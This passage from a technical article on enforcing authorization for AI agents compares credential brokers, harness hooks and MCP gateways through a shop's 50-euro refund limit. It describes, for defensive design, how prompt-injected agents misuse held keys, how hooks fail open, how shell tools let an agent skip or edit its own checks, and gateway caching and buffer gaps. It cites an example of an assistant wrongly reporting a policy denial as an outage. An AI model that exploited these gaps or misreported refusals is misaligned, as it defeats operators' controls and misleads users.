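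DPoP also does not determine whether an action is allowed. The standard proof leaves out the body of the request, so if the amount is in the body, the same proof fits a refund of 40 euros or 400. Fett and colleagues exclude attacks by code that runs inside the legitimate program. A malicious script in a web application may be unable to copy the private key but can still use it to sign. An agent under prompt injection poses much the same problem, because it is the legitimate holder of the key and signs its own harmful requests.

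The private key also needs protection. In Hartman's design, the agent generates the key pair, and Hartman acknowledges that an attacker who extracts both the token and the private key defeats the binding. Hardware or software that signs with the key without releasing it makes the key harder to extract.

### The dispute over proxying and minting

In *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* (July 2026), Posta argues that Hartman has the order backward and that most enterprises should use proxying first. Hartman prefers minting but relies on DPoP to make stolen tokens useless, and according to Posta, GitHub's personal access tokens, ordinary API keys and the great majority of tokens for online business software have no such check. Minting for these services would put a bearer token in the agent's memory, and Posta adds that even a short-lived token is a reusable secret in a system that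 nobody trusts to hold one.

Posta says few services support DPoP, but the article gives no count, and Posta's company, Solo, sells a gateway that does the proxying. Still, anyone can check whether a particular service supports DPoP, and Hartman partly concedes the point in the draft. For services without DPoP support, Hartman sends calls through a proxy that verifies the agent's proof before it attaches the real credential. If Posta is right, following Hartman's rules would put most services behind the proxy anyway.

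Hartman limits the proxy because all traffic passes through it, so it can become a bottleneck, and because it has to parse every service's requests and responses. Minting has run at very large scale in the major clouds. An agent that moves large files between cloud storage and a database may be better off with narrow tokens than with a proxy that carries every byte, provided the cloud can limit the tokens to those files. Posta's order suits the shop better because the shop makes a modest number of small requests to a service whose only key is broad, and needs a check on each amount.

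Posta overstates one advantage of proxying, though, by writing that nothing on the agent's side of the connection is worth stealing. In the flow Posta describes, the agent's software sends the gateway a token that identifies the user. Someone who stole that token and could reach the gateway might be able to use the user's accounts, within the limits of the gateway's policy.

DPoP can close that gap, because the same company controls the agent's software and the broker and can add support to both. In Sweeney's proposal, the agent sends a delegation token and a DPoP proof to a server, which checks both, calls the service with the stored credential and returns only the response. The delegation token names the permitted operation and resource and can restrict the arguments. The shop could issue a token that allows a refund of at most 50 euros on order A-1073, a limit its payment service does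 not support. The shop's own server enforces the limit, so the payment service does not have to change.

### Obtaining a token for each user

The shop owns its payment key, so an employee can put it in the broker once. An agent that works in users' own accounts needs a separate token for each user and service. Most services issue these through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without revealing the password.

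In the gateway that Posta describes, a user, Alice, first logs in through her company's identity provider, which handles employee sign-ins. If the agent then calls GitHub for her and the gateway has no GitHub token for her, the gateway holds back the call and returns a link. Alice opens the link in her browser and approves the access, and GitHub issues an access token and a refresh token, which can obtain new access tokens later. The gateway stores both under Alice's identity and attaches the access token to her later calls. Her approval happens outside the agent's environment, so the agent sees neither her password nor the tokens.

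Token exchange can sometimes avoid this step. Under RFC 8693, the OAuth standard for token exchange, a program presents one token to an authorization server and receives another for a different service, often with a narrower scope. The broker can do this for the agent when a call arrives. But the service has to accept tokens issued this way, and Posta notes that a company's identity provider can't exchange a login for a GitHub token.

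Token exchange can also leave it unclear who requested access when one agent delegates to another. Sweeney describes a flaw, disclosed in February 2026, that lets a compromised intermediary combine a user's token from one delegation with an agent's token from another. The authorization server then signs a token recording a delegation that never took place, and a broker that relies on it could let an agent into the wrong user's account.

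A newer proposal, the IETF's *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (2026), or ID-JAG, uses the company identity provider that many business services already trust for sign-in. As Kasselman and colleagues describe it, the program sends evidence of the user's login to the identity provider and receives a signed statement. It then exchanges the statement for an access token at the service's authorization server. Alice would see no approval page, because the company's administrators would have set in advance which programs may have access.

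ID-JAG moves that decision from each employee to the company, which can apply one policy and withdraw access centrally. Posta objects that ID-JAG works only when both the identity provider and the service support it, which few do so far, and that it still produces an access token. Something has to store that token between calls, unless the program repeats the whole exchange every time. Even the free version of Posta's gateway caches the tokens it gets through exchange.

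So a token store remains, but its contents can be less dangerous. A broker can discard a short-lived token from an exchange and get another without involving Alice. A refresh token from her approval in the browser is harder to discard, because without it the broker has to ask her again. A thief who stole the refresh token might keep access to her account for a long time.

Some designs accept this risk. Sweeney cites a proposal to give agents their own refresh tokens so they can work while the user is offline. Sweeney's alternative keeps the refresh tokens on the server and gives the agent only short-lived delegation tokens. The agent can still work while the user is offline.

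### Misuse through the broker

Brokering keeps the agent from reading the key, so the agent's effective authority through that key is P ∩ A. If the policy is loose, P ∩ A can be as large as A. Docker's approvals, for example, specify which domains may receive a credential but not which operations the agent may perform there. If the shop used only such a rule, the agent could perform all 40 of the payment service's operations through the proxy without seeing the key.

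The same applies to the developer's own credentials. In one of Docker's examples, the proxy uses the token from the developer's existing GitHub login. The agent cannot copy the token, but during the session it can do whatever the token permits at the approved GitHub addresses, perhaps in projects unrelated to its task. With SSH, the agent can get signatures made with a private key it cannot read. An attacker who controls the agent through prompt injection can use the token or the key in the same way while the sandbox is running.

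The broker can therefore become a confused deputy, just as the refund tool can. Sweeney writes that keeping credentials away from agents eliminates the confused deputy problem for credential theft, but the customer who wants a 400-euro refund for a 40-euro lamp doesn't need to steal the key.

Preventing misuse requires a policy about the action itself. Hartman proposes automatically approving low-risk requests that fit the agent's normal pattern and requiring a person to approve riskier ones. For destructive requests, that person must also prove their identity with a physical security key or something similar. If nobody answers an approval request within five minutes, the broker denies it by default.

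Human approval brings back the risk that a false reason will get a request approved. Hartman requires the automatic decision point to ignore the agent's stated reason, but the person approving the request sees it. An agent that has accepted a customer's false story can repeat it in the request, and a busy employee may believe it. Hartman also expects people who receive many legitimate requests to start approving them without looking. Hartman suggests limiting the number of requests and occasionally sending test requests, but concedes that technical controls cannot fully solve the problem.

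The shop's broker can enforce the 50-euro limit without human judgement. Before attaching the key, it can read the amount in each refund request and refuse any request above the limit.

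## Checks inside the agent's own software

A broker checks a refund after the request has left the agent's environment. The harness can check the request earlier, because it has to run every call to the shop's own tools. Many harnesses let a developer insert a function that runs after the model chooses a tool and before the tool executes. The function receives the tool's name and arguments, and can allow, change or block the call. If it blocks the call, it can give a reason, which the model reads in place of the tool's result.

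### Hooks in Claude Code

In Claude Code, a function at this point is called a PreToolUse hook. Suppose the model proposes a refund of 400 euros. As Anthropic describes the process, Claude Code first compares the tool's name with the hook's matcher, a pattern that selects the tools the hook applies to. If the name matches, the hook receives the call as structured data. The shop's hook would read the amount and return something like this:

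```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
    "permissionDecision": "deny",
    "permissionDecisionReason": "Refunds above 50 euros need a manager's approval."
  }
}
```

If a hook returns "deny", Claude Code blocks the call and shows the model the reason. A hook can also return "allow"; "ask", which puts the question to a person; or "defer", which pauses an unattended run so that the program that started it can get an answer. If several hooks disagree, "deny" takes precedence. A hook can also rewrite the call's arguments. If a hook returns nothing, Claude Code's ordinary permission rules still apply.

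The hook can be a local script, but it can also send the call to a web address or ask another model for a decision. The decision point can therefore be on a different machine while the enforcement point stays in the harness.

Some actions never reach a PreToolUse hook. When a user mentions a file with the @ sign, Claude Code inserts the file's contents into the prompt without a tool call, so a hook that guards file reading does not run. Typing the name of a skill, a stored set of instructions, also bypasses the hook. Anthropic offers separate controls for both cases. The tool that ends a conversation bypasses the hook too. A hook can also miss commands on Windows if its author matches only the Bash tool, because Claude Code may send them through PowerShell.

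By default, most hooks fail open. If the script crashes, times out or is not at the configured path, the call continues as if the hook had made no decision. Exit code 2 blocks a call, but exit code 1, the usual Unix code for failure, does not. A typo in a file path could therefore remove the shop's refund limit and leave only an error notice in the transcript. To make script and web hooks fail closed, the shop would need to set `onFailure: "block"`, which is available in recent versions.

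### Guardrails in OpenAI's SDK

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, attaches the check to the tool itself. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a tool guardrail can allow the call, skip it and send the model a message, or raise an error that halts the run.

These guardrails cover only function tools, meaning functions the developer has written and registered as tools. They do not cover OpenAI's hosted tools or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files. They also do not cover handoffs, in which one agent passes the conversation to another, because handoffs take a different path through the software. OpenAI notes that an agent used as a tool has no direct setting for tool guardrails.

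The SDK also has input guardrails, which check the user's message. By default they run at the same time as the model, so the agent may already have called a tool by the time a guardrail rejects the message. A refund limit therefore belongs on the refund tool. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the same advice for any tool with side effects. The developer can also mark a tool as needing approval, and the SDK then pauses the run before the call. The application can save the paused run and resume it after a manager decides.

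### The argument for deciding in the harness

Pappas (2026) argues for this placement in *Secure Agents* with an invented example. An employee asks an internal assistant to cancel a supplier's contract. Because the contract is worth more than $10,000, a manager must approve the cancellation. A policy server between the assistant and the procurement system correctly refuses the call with the web status code 403, but the assistant mistakes this for a network fault. It tries three times, then tells the employee that the procurement system is not responding, so she reports a nonexistent outage.

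Pappas concludes that a remote policy server is well placed to decide whether a tool call is allowed, but poorly placed to communicate with the model. A hook in the harness could tell the model that the cancellation needs a manager's approval, and the model could ask the employee to get it. The harness also already has the user's identity, roles and session, which a remote server has to receive over the network. The check adds no network hop, and Pappas says each decision takes microseconds. A team can add the check by writing one function, with no changes needed from the operators of the network or the payment service.

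To test the design, Pappas wrote one policy in Cedar, a language for authorization rules, and connected it to two frameworks, Pi and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. In each of the six test cases, the policy produced the same decision in both frameworks.

The published results support the claim about deciding more strongly than the claim about communicating. In the test case where a cancellation lacks a manager's approval, the model receives the reason "no permit matched", which, like a 403, doesn't mention a manager. Only two of the five refusals name the rule that caused them. The model gets a useful explanation only if somebody writes one, whether the check runs in the harness or on a server.

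A remote check can also return a reason for its decision. MCP lets a tool report an error as text that the model reads, so a proxy that understands MCP could return the sentence about the manager. In Claude Code, a hook can request a decision from a remote server and pass the server's reason to the model. Pappas is right that a bare status code doesn't give the model a reason, but a team can fix that without moving the decision into the agent's process.

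The harness's stronger advantage is its access to the whole conversation, which lets it apply rules that depend on what the customer asked for. A payment service that receives an order number and an amount cannot determine whether the customer wanted a refund or a replacement. But an attacker can also write in the conversation, so a hook can confirm only that a customer reported a broken lamp, not that the lamp is broken.

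### What the check shares with the agent

Anderson's first requirement was that the mechanism be tamper-proof. A guardrail in the Agents SDK is a function in the same process as the rest of the harness. A script hook in Claude Code runs as a separate process, but Anthropic warns that it has the user's full permissions. It also inherits most of the harness's environment variables, which may include keys.

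This sharing is less dangerous if the agent can only propose calls to a few named tools. The danger comes from other code running in the same place, such as a faulty plugin, a malicious software package or a command the agent wrote.

Claude Code reads a project's hooks from a settings file in the project folder and normally applies edits to that file during a session. A program that can write to the file can therefore change the check. Administrators can prevent this by defining hooks in managed settings, which user or project settings cannot switch off, and by keeping the scripts those hooks run out of the agent's reach.

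The payment key is often on the same machine as the check. In a simple setup, the harness starts the MCP server there and gives it the key through a configuration file or an environment variable. The check and the key then depend on the same user account, so anyone who takes over that account controls both. Pappas avoids this by pairing the hook with a credential broker.

Each framework also needs its own connection to the check. Pappas could use the same policy file in Pi and the Claude Agent SDK, but had to write separate code for each to intercept calls and collect the facts for each decision. Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard* shows the same problem in a commercial product, with separate adapters for the JavaScript and Python versions of OpenAI's SDK and more for other frameworks. Neither OpenAI adapter covers MCP tools, hosted tools, or computer and shell tools. If the shop adds a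 second agent in another framework, the refund limit does not apply to it until somebody connects the check to that framework.

### Why a shell tool is the decisive weakness

Most coding agents have a shell tool, which takes a command as text and runs it on the computer. This tool undermines a check in the harness more than any other.

A refund call has two arguments with fixed meanings, so a rule can compare one of them with 50. A shell command is a program that can start other programs or run a file that an earlier command created, and its text need not mention payments. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no general procedure can determine from a program's text whether it will behave in a given way. In practice, the hook receives even less than the full program, because a command's effect also depends on files and services outside its text.

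A hook can still catch many destructive commands, so it is useful against honest mistakes. But Anthropic calls its filter for selecting shell commands best-effort and recommends the permission system for firm rules. Even a list of permitted commands allows almost everything the shell does if it includes a language interpreter, a build tool, or any other program that runs other code.

Without a sandbox, the command usually runs under the harness's own user account, so it may be able to edit the hook's configuration as well as use the payment key directly. One tool can then defeat Anderson's first two requirements, since it can both skip the check and alter it. Pappas's example has this problem because the company built the assistant on a coding agent. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, but the published hook ignores every tool except the one that cancels contracts, so calls to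 the other tools never reach Cedar.

The shop's refund agent doesn't need a shell, so the simplest remedy is to leave it out. An agent that does need one should run its commands in an environment that contains neither the key nor the check. OpenAI similarly recommends that, for agents that do security testing, a separate policy component or reviewer examine the exact action, and that independent limits on files, network and identity back up the tool guardrails.

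An organisation can test such isolation. The Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard from OWASP, a community that publishes security guidance, lists 191 requirements that an assessor should be able to verify, and includes a chapter on agents. The shop could test its isolation by running a program with the agent's own permissions that tries to read the payment key, change the refund policy and stop the component that makes authorization decisions. All three attempts should fail.

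### Rules about where data came from

A simple hook checks one call at a time, but some calls are harmful only because of what came before them. For example, an agent can safely email a summary of a public document, but the same email is a leak if the agent has read a secret file and a stranger's instructions before sending it.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called FORGE. It adds code to the agent framework at the points where the framework calls a model or runs a tool. This code records each message, call and result in a graph, and draws an edge from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. FORGE holds each tool call while it evaluates the policy against the graph.

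The policies are in Datalog, a logic language for databases. In simplified form, the rule against leaks is:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The monitor denies any action that sends data outside and depends on both untrusted input and secret data. Other rules pass the "untrusted" and "secret" labels along the edges of the graph, so an email that depends on a summary of a secret file also counts as secret. A denial overrides any rule that allows the action, and the model receives an explanation. Evaluation always finishes with a definite answer, because the number of facts is finite and Datalog restricts how rules can use negation.

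In a small test with GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, an injected instruction made the agent send secret merger plans to an attacker in all five trials, even though a prompt forbade it. With FORGE, the attack never succeeded, and the agent still completed the legitimate task every time. The average time per scenario rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds, depending on the policy.

On AgentDojo, a larger benchmark of attacks on agents, attacks succeeded in 14.1 percent of runs when the prompt repeated the user's request as a defence. Adding FORGE reduced this to 0.9 percent, but when there was no attack, the agent completed only 62.5 percent of ordinary tasks, down from 83.7 percent. With an older method that tracks the flow of information more coarsely, it completed 33.2 percent.

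The monitor improved results on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that include cancellations and refunds. Palumbo and colleagues translated the written rules for airline and retail agents into Datalog and tested three leading models of early 2026. Average success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent on airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent on retail tasks. The median decision took less than a millisecond. One airline rule blocks a booking with checked bags if the customer has not asked for any, and enforcing it requires access to the conversation.

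These gains are consistent with Pappas's argument that a model can recover from a refusal if it learns the reason. However, the comparison was with agents that had no enforcement, so it does not show whether explaining the refusals contributed to the gains. A test of the argument would compare the same refusals with and without an explanation.

FORGE's formal guarantee requires that every relevant action pass through the monitor before it takes effect and that the recorded facts be accurate. Palumbo and colleagues also exclude policies that authorize an agent to alter the monitor, its policy or the state of its process. That exclusion would probably cover a policy that allowed arbitrary shell commands under the harness's own account.

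### Where Microsoft's toolkit runs

Microsoft describes its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit as a layer between MCP servers and the MCP client, the part of the harness that connects to them. The toolkit scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions, checks each call against fixed rules and inspects the responses. It was still in public preview in April 2026.

A layer between client and server could be a separate proxy or a library inside the client, and this choice determines how much the check can withstand. The toolkit has software kits for five programming languages and integrations for more than 20 agent frameworks. Microsoft's documentation lists `governanceMiddleware` and `createGovernedTool`, which suggests code that wraps tools inside the agent's program. If so, the toolkit probably runs in the agent's own process and has the same weaknesses as other hooks, including the need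 to wrap every tool. The shop could get stronger isolation by running the toolkit's rules in a separate service that also holds the payment key.

In Microsoft's internal test of 60 prompts, 45 of them attacks, an agent whose only safeguard was safety instructions in its prompt had a violation rate of 26.67 percent. This result supports adding a check outside the model, but it does not measure how well the toolkit works. Checking a call against typical policy rules added less than a millisecond. The toolkit's April version checked each call separately, so it could miss a harmful sequence of individually permitted calls, which is the kind of case FORGE's graph addresses.

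### The refund agent with a check in its harness

For the shop, the answers to the five questions depend on whether the agent also has a shell. The table covers the case where the harness runs shell commands under its own user account and the shop has no separate broker.

| | Named tools only | With a shell tool |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the check run? | In the harness or under its user account | In the same place, where the agent's commands can also run |
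| What can it see? | The amount, the order number and the conversation | The same, but for shell commands only the text |
| Who holds the payment key? | The harness or an MCP server it starts | The same program, and commands may be able to read the key |
| What happens to a 400-euro refund? | The hook blocks it and gives the model a reason | The hook blocks the refund tool, but a command may get through |
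| What if the agent calls the payment service directly? | It has no tool for doing so | The call succeeds if the command can use the key and reach the service |

A check in the harness can enforce the 50-euro limit on this agent if the agent has only named tools and the hook fails closed. It does not restrict the nightly bookkeeping script, which uses the same key without going through the harness.

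If the shop adds a shell, it should keep the hook for its explanations and enforce the limit again outside the agent's environment, where the key is. The hook can return an early message that a refund needs a manager, and a mistake in the hook leads to a confusing refusal instead of a 400-euro loss.

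## Checks in a proxy between agent and tools

A gateway is a proxy between agents and tools that enforces policy on the requests passing through it. It applies the same 50-euro limit to every agent behind it, whatever framework the agent uses. A hook in the harness covers only one program, so the shop would have to connect another hook for each agent it added. The gateway's check can also run on a machine where the agent has no account.

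An ordinary web gateway decides whether to allow a request based on its destination address, headers and caller. Jausovec (2026) points out in *7 practical MCP policies with agentgateway* that this is not enough for MCP, which sends many operations to a single address. Even when a header names the tool, details such as a refund amount are in the body, so a gateway for agents has to read the MCP message itself. Agentgateway (2026), an open-source project in the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, does this.

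### A refund through the gateway

Suppose the model proposes a refund of 400 euros, and the harness sends the tool call to the gateway instead of the MCP server.

1. The gateway authenticates the agent, usually by checking a signed token.
2. It parses the message and finds the tool's name and arguments.
3. It maps them to a policy question about who wants to do what, and to which object.
4. It sends the question to the decision point and holds the call until the answer arrives.
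5. If the answer is yes, it attaches any credential the next server needs and forwards the call. If the answer is no, it returns an error, and the MCP server never receives the call.

Olivier (2026), in *Governing AI agents at the gateway with Cerbos and agentgateway*, describes a working version that uses a decision point sold by his company, Cerbos. The agent runs in a sandbox whose only way out is the gateway. At start-up it obtains a separate token for each server it may use, so a token stolen from the payments traffic does not work for the customer database. The gateway adds the upstream key after the check, so a refused call never carries the key. Because the gateway checks every call, an administrator can revoke the agent's task mid-run and the next call will fail.

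A token that identifies the agent may not identify the person the agent is working for. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) requires a signature on each user's message. Every tool call must then refer to the latest verified message, and the gateway applies that user's permissions. A stranger who writes "I am the owner" gains no permissions, because the text does not affect the verified identity. This would not protect the shop from a genuine customer who lies, though. Kodathala notes that only limits on arguments and on the number of calls constrain an attack that uses the current user's own permissions.

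### The question and the reply

Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, define a common format for the exchange between enforcement point and decision point. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, made it final in January 2026. People usually call it AuthZEN, after the working group that wrote it. For the 400-euro refund, the gateway could send this:

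```json
{
  "subject": { "type": "agent", "id": "support-refunds" },
  "action": {
    "name": "refund_payment",
    "properties": { "amount_eur": 400 }
  },
  "resource": { "type": "order", "id": "A-1073" },
  "context": { "time": "2026-12-04T10:15:00Z" }
}
```

The subject, action and resource are compulsory, and the context is optional. The decision point would reply:

```json
{
  "decision": false,
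  "context": {
    "reason": "Refunds above 50 euros need a manager's approval."
  }
}
```

The only compulsory part of the reply is the decision, which is true or false.

The standard does not specify where each fact belongs. The amount above is a property of the action, but Cerbos's integration with agentgateway makes a call's arguments an attribute of the resource, so a policy that reads the amount from the action will not find it there. A draft called COAZ would standardize this mapping for MCP tools. The decision point also relies on the values it receives, so if the gateway misreads 400 as 40, the policy will approve the refund.

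A denial can also be misread when two products use status codes differently. AuthZEN returns a denial as `false` with HTTP status 200, the usual code for success, because the decision point has processed the request successfully. Codes such as 401 indicate a problem with the request itself. But agentgateway's *External authorization* says that when agentgateway consults a service over plain HTTP, it treats any status from 200 to 299 as approval. A team that connected the two would need an adapter that turns `false` into an error code, because passing the 200 along unchanged would turn every denial into an approval. Cerbos's integration uses a different interface, which comes from the proxy Envoy.

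The model can receive the reason given in the reply. In Olivier's demonstration, an agent with a $50 refund limit asks to refund $9,000. The policy returns a reason and the role that may approve larger refunds, and the agent updates the support ticket to tell the customer that the request needs escalation.

A reply could also say that the action must wait for something else, such as a manager's approval. The OpenID Foundation (2026) announced a draft profile for such cases. In its example, an agent that pays suppliers attempts a transfer above a threshold. The agent gets a reference to the pending request and can resume later. After a manager approves the transfer through the company's usual process, the decision point evaluates the policy again in case the facts have changed.

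### Accepting, refusing and rewriting

*Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy* (Baran, 2026) compares two ways Cerbos has connected its decision point to a proxy.

With agentgateway, the check runs outside the proxy. The gateway sends a description of the call to Cerbos and waits for a decision. Cerbos can allow or block the call but cannot change its content. If Cerbos blocks the call, the gateway rejects it with status code 403. The same check covers requests to language models, so the company does not pay a provider for requests that its policy forbids.

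The other proxy is LiteLLM, which gives applications one address for many models and, increasingly, for MCP tools. A developer can add a pre-call hook, a function that runs inside the proxy and can reject or alter a request before it leaves (LiteLLM, *Modify / Reject Incoming Requests*). *How to secure AI agents and MCP tools at the gateway* (Olivier, 2026) describes a hook that rejects a request for a forbidden model with a 403. If a request offers the model a forbidden tool, the hook removes that tool and lets the request through. When the agent calls an MCP tool, the hook has Cerbos check the arguments before the call leaves the proxy.

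Removing a tool from a list is fairly safe because it only reduces what the agent can do. Rewriting a call's arguments is riskier. If a hook lowered the 400-euro refund to 50, the payment service would pay an amount that nobody had requested, and the agent might still tell the customer that 400 euros were on the way. The shop is better off refusing the call. A proxy that rewrites arguments should request authorization for the final version, or it reopens the gap between approval and action that He and Yu describe.

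Baran's contrast applies to these two integrations more than to the products themselves. agentgateway's external service can add headers to a request or insert a token. Jausovec also describes a separate kind of agentgateway processor that can change a call's arguments or remove secrets from its result. Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* says that Google's gateway for agents can hand traffic to an outside service that may modify it. A buyer therefore has to check what a particular connection can change.

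A hook inside the proxy also works only if the proxy loads it. In earlier versions of LiteLLM, if a developer registered a hook by naming its class instead of an instance of that class, the proxy started normally and served traffic but never ran the hook, without an error or log entry. Current versions reject this faulty configuration. The shop could catch this kind of failure by sending a forbidden refund through the gateway after every change and confirming that it fails. Anyone who gets malicious code into the proxy, as attackers did with some LiteLLM builds, also controls the hook.

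### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

A gateway can leave forbidden tools out of the list it gives an agent. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) measured how much this helps by giving three models 200 tasks, each worded to draw the model towards a tool outside its role. In one task, a supposed finance chief messaged an analytics agent to demand an urgent $5,000 refund, and Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the agent, chose the refund tool.

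| Model | Forbidden tools visible, no instructions | Visible, but forbidden in the prompt | Removed by the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool. Two of the models are small, and all three are old. The test also forced them to choose a tool, which probably raised the rates. The zeros follow from the design, because a model that must pick from a list cannot pick a tool that isn't on it.

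In a second test, the models could decline to call a tool. When no permitted tool could do the job, Qwen made no call in 86 percent of cases with the forbidden tools hidden, compared with 35 percent with only a prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99 percent of these cases with either method. Hiding the tools also lowered Qwen's success on ordinary permitted tasks, which was 48.6 percent with hidden tools and 60.7 percent with the prompt.

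Hiding a tool works only if the agent chooses from the gateway's list. An attacker who knows the name `refund_payment` can include it in a prompt injection, and an agent that can run code can write the MCP message itself. Similarly, LiteLLM warns that a caller who knows a hidden model's name can still use the model unless the pre-call hook rejects the request. Uppala's proxy and agentgateway therefore check permission again when a call arrives.

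The shop cannot hide the refund tool from the agent, because the agent needs it to refund the 40-euro lamp. Only a check on the individual call can distinguish a 40-euro refund from a 400-euro one.

Hiding tools is still useful where it fits, because a model that never sees a tool does not plan to use it or waste turns on calls that will fail. Baran adds that the proxy should log each removal, because the application receives a normal response and may not notice that a tool is missing.

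agentgateway's built-in rules both filter the list and check the call. (Baran writes that neither proxy filters the list for each caller, which fits the external check but not these rules.) However, agentgateway's *MCP authorization* states that the rules cannot read a call's arguments, which become available only afterwards, for the log. They could keep the refund tool away from an analytics agent, but the 50-euro limit needs the external check or one of the separate processors.

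The default of the built-in rules also conflicts with Saltzer and Schroeder's advice. With no rules, agentgateway permits everything. With only deny rules, it permits every tool they do not name, including tools that the MCP server adds later. Once there is an allow rule, the gateway refuses any tool that no allow rule covers.

### What the gateway cannot judge

A gateway has no effect on traffic that does not cross it. Kodathala tested two agent programs that kept their own shell, file and web tools alongside a gateway, and the model performed the sensitive action with the built-in tools, bypassing the gateway. A gateway also misses messages between a harness and an MCP server that the harness starts on its own machine, because they never reach the network. The shop can have the gateway start the server instead, which agentgateway supports, but it also has to remove the built-in tools that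 overlap with the gateway's or restrict where the agent's environment can connect.

Long messages cause a different problem. agentgateway can send a request's body to the external service, and it buffers 8,192 bytes by default. One setting lets it send only the beginning of a longer message. An attacker could then persuade the agent to put so much text in an early argument that the amount falls outside the buffer. An ordinary refund call is far below the limit, so the shop can leave that setting off and refuse any call in which the policy finds no amount.

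Rules about arguments also depend on the tool staying the same. The policy in Olivier's agentgateway example permits refunds for support staff and then denies those where `amount_cents` is above 5,000. If the refund tool's developers renamed that field, the denial might no longer match, but the permission would still apply. Baran recommends denying calls that lack the expected field, so that an unannounced change stops refunds instead of removing the limit. This check would still miss a change of unit. If `amount_cents` began to hold whole euros, a 400-euro refund would arrive as 400 and pass the limit of 5,000. The shop therefore needs to review changes to the tool's arguments together with the policy.

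The gateway receives A-1073 only as text, and nothing in the call shows whether the shop has already refunded the lamp or whether the order belongs to this customer. Someone has to match the argument to a record and give the decision point facts about that record. In Olivier's LiteLLM example, the policy compares the ticket number in the call with the ticket assigned to the caller, and the amount with the caller's refund limit. The assigned ticket and the limit both come with the caller's identity, so the policy doesn't need access to the payment records. A rule that allows one refund per order would need that access.

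A more detailed token would not solve this. The authorization server fixes a token's scopes when it issues the token, before anyone knows the arguments of a later call (Olivier, 2026, *MCP authorization standards*).

Caching authorization decisions saves time but can let refunds bypass the limit. agentgateway can cache the external service's answers, but according to its documentation, the cache key must include every property the policy uses. The documentation's example uses the method, path and authorization header as the key and keeps each answer for five minutes. MCP calls from one agent to one server can share all three, so the approval of a 40-euro refund could also let through a 400-euro refund a minute later. Adding the amount and order number to the key would prevent this, but the agent could still refund the same lamp twice. Caching is off by default, and the shop should leave it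 off for refunds.

### A default that lets the caller choose its permissions

*AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source gateway from the security company Tuskira. The gateway follows most of the design described so far. With each request, an agent sends a gateway key and the name of a profile, which lists the tools the agent may use. The gateway checks both at the time of each call, even for tools it has hidden. It also acts as the credential broker for approved calls.

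By default, however, a gateway key has no fixed profile, and the caller names one in a request header. Someone who steals such a key can request any profile, and a prompt-injected agent can do the same if it can write its own requests.

Suppose the shop has one profile for refunds up to 50 euros and another, for managers, with no limit. The check still runs on every call and the payment key stays hidden, but the agent can make refunds of any size by naming the managers' profile. P for this agent is then the union of all the profiles. Tuskira lets an administrator bind each key to one profile, so that a stolen key gives access only to the tools in that profile. Kodathala's gateway avoids the problem by never taking the active user's identity from the agent program.

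For local testing, the example configuration also lets the gateway connect to the host machine and to services on its own loopback address, which normally accept connections only from the same computer. Tuskira tells users to remove both exceptions on any shared system.

### How much time the check adds

Of the parts of the path that researchers have measured, the authorization decision takes the least time. Uppala's proxy took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to authenticate an agent and return its list of tools, and less than 4.5 milliseconds in 99 percent of 1,000 requests. A database query took almost all of that time, while applying the authorization rule took about 0.002 milliseconds. The test ran on a single machine and measured listing tools, not calling them.

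Kodathala, who has published the code, measured at most 0.03 milliseconds to decide on a call, and cites 53 milliseconds for another system that consults a cloud registry. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) reports less than a microsecond for its decision logic and 0.1 to 5 milliseconds for reading stored facts, depending on the database.

Passing through a proxy also takes time. In *Enforcing Application-Layer Policies in eBPF* (2026), the Envoy proxy added 3.4 milliseconds per request to a test application made of many small services, almost half of the total request time. *SafeNom* (2026) measured the time added by the policy alone by switching a filter in Envoy on and off, and found it was 0.16 milliseconds for each call between services.

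A check in the harness is not always faster. *CATP* (2026) measured a local hook that added about 85 milliseconds per call in both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The hook loads and evaluates a policy, then writes a tamper-evident record to disk, which is much more work than the in-process decision in *Secure Agents*.

The only figure for agentgateway with Cerbos comes from the vendor, whose Olivier says decisions come back in milliseconds. None of these studies timed a tool call through a gateway to a separate decision point over a busy network. But the model calls in Kodathala's tests took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds, so even an extra 50 milliseconds would hardly change how long a customer waits for a refund.

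An outage matters more than these delays. By default, agentgateway waits two seconds for the external service. Olivier's configuration then refuses the call, so refunds stop whenever the decision point is down. Baran cites guidance in which CoSAI, an industry group for AI security, asks companies to plan for outages, for example by handing the work to a person.

### The refund agent behind a gateway

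The gateway's effect on the refund agent depends mostly on where the payment key is stored. The gateway can store the key and attach it to approved calls, or the agent's environment can store the key and send it with each call for the gateway to forward.

| | Gateway holds the payment key | Gateway forwards the agent's key |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the check run? | On a separate machine that the agent cannot alter | In the same place |
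| What can it see? | The agent's identity, the amount and the order number, but not the shop's records | The same |
| Who holds the payment key? | The gateway | The agent's environment |
| What happens to a 400-euro refund? | The gateway refuses it and can return a reason | The gateway refuses it if the call comes through the gateway |
| What if the agent calls the payment service directly? | The service rejects the request because it has no key | The refund succeeds unless the network blocks the connection |

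In a variant of the first arrangement, the payment key stays in the MCP server and the gateway holds only the credential for reaching that server. Jausovec shows how agentgateway can keep a separate credential for each server and send it only to that server. The variant protects the refund limit equally well, as long as the agent cannot read the MCP server's key and the server accepts calls only from the gateway.

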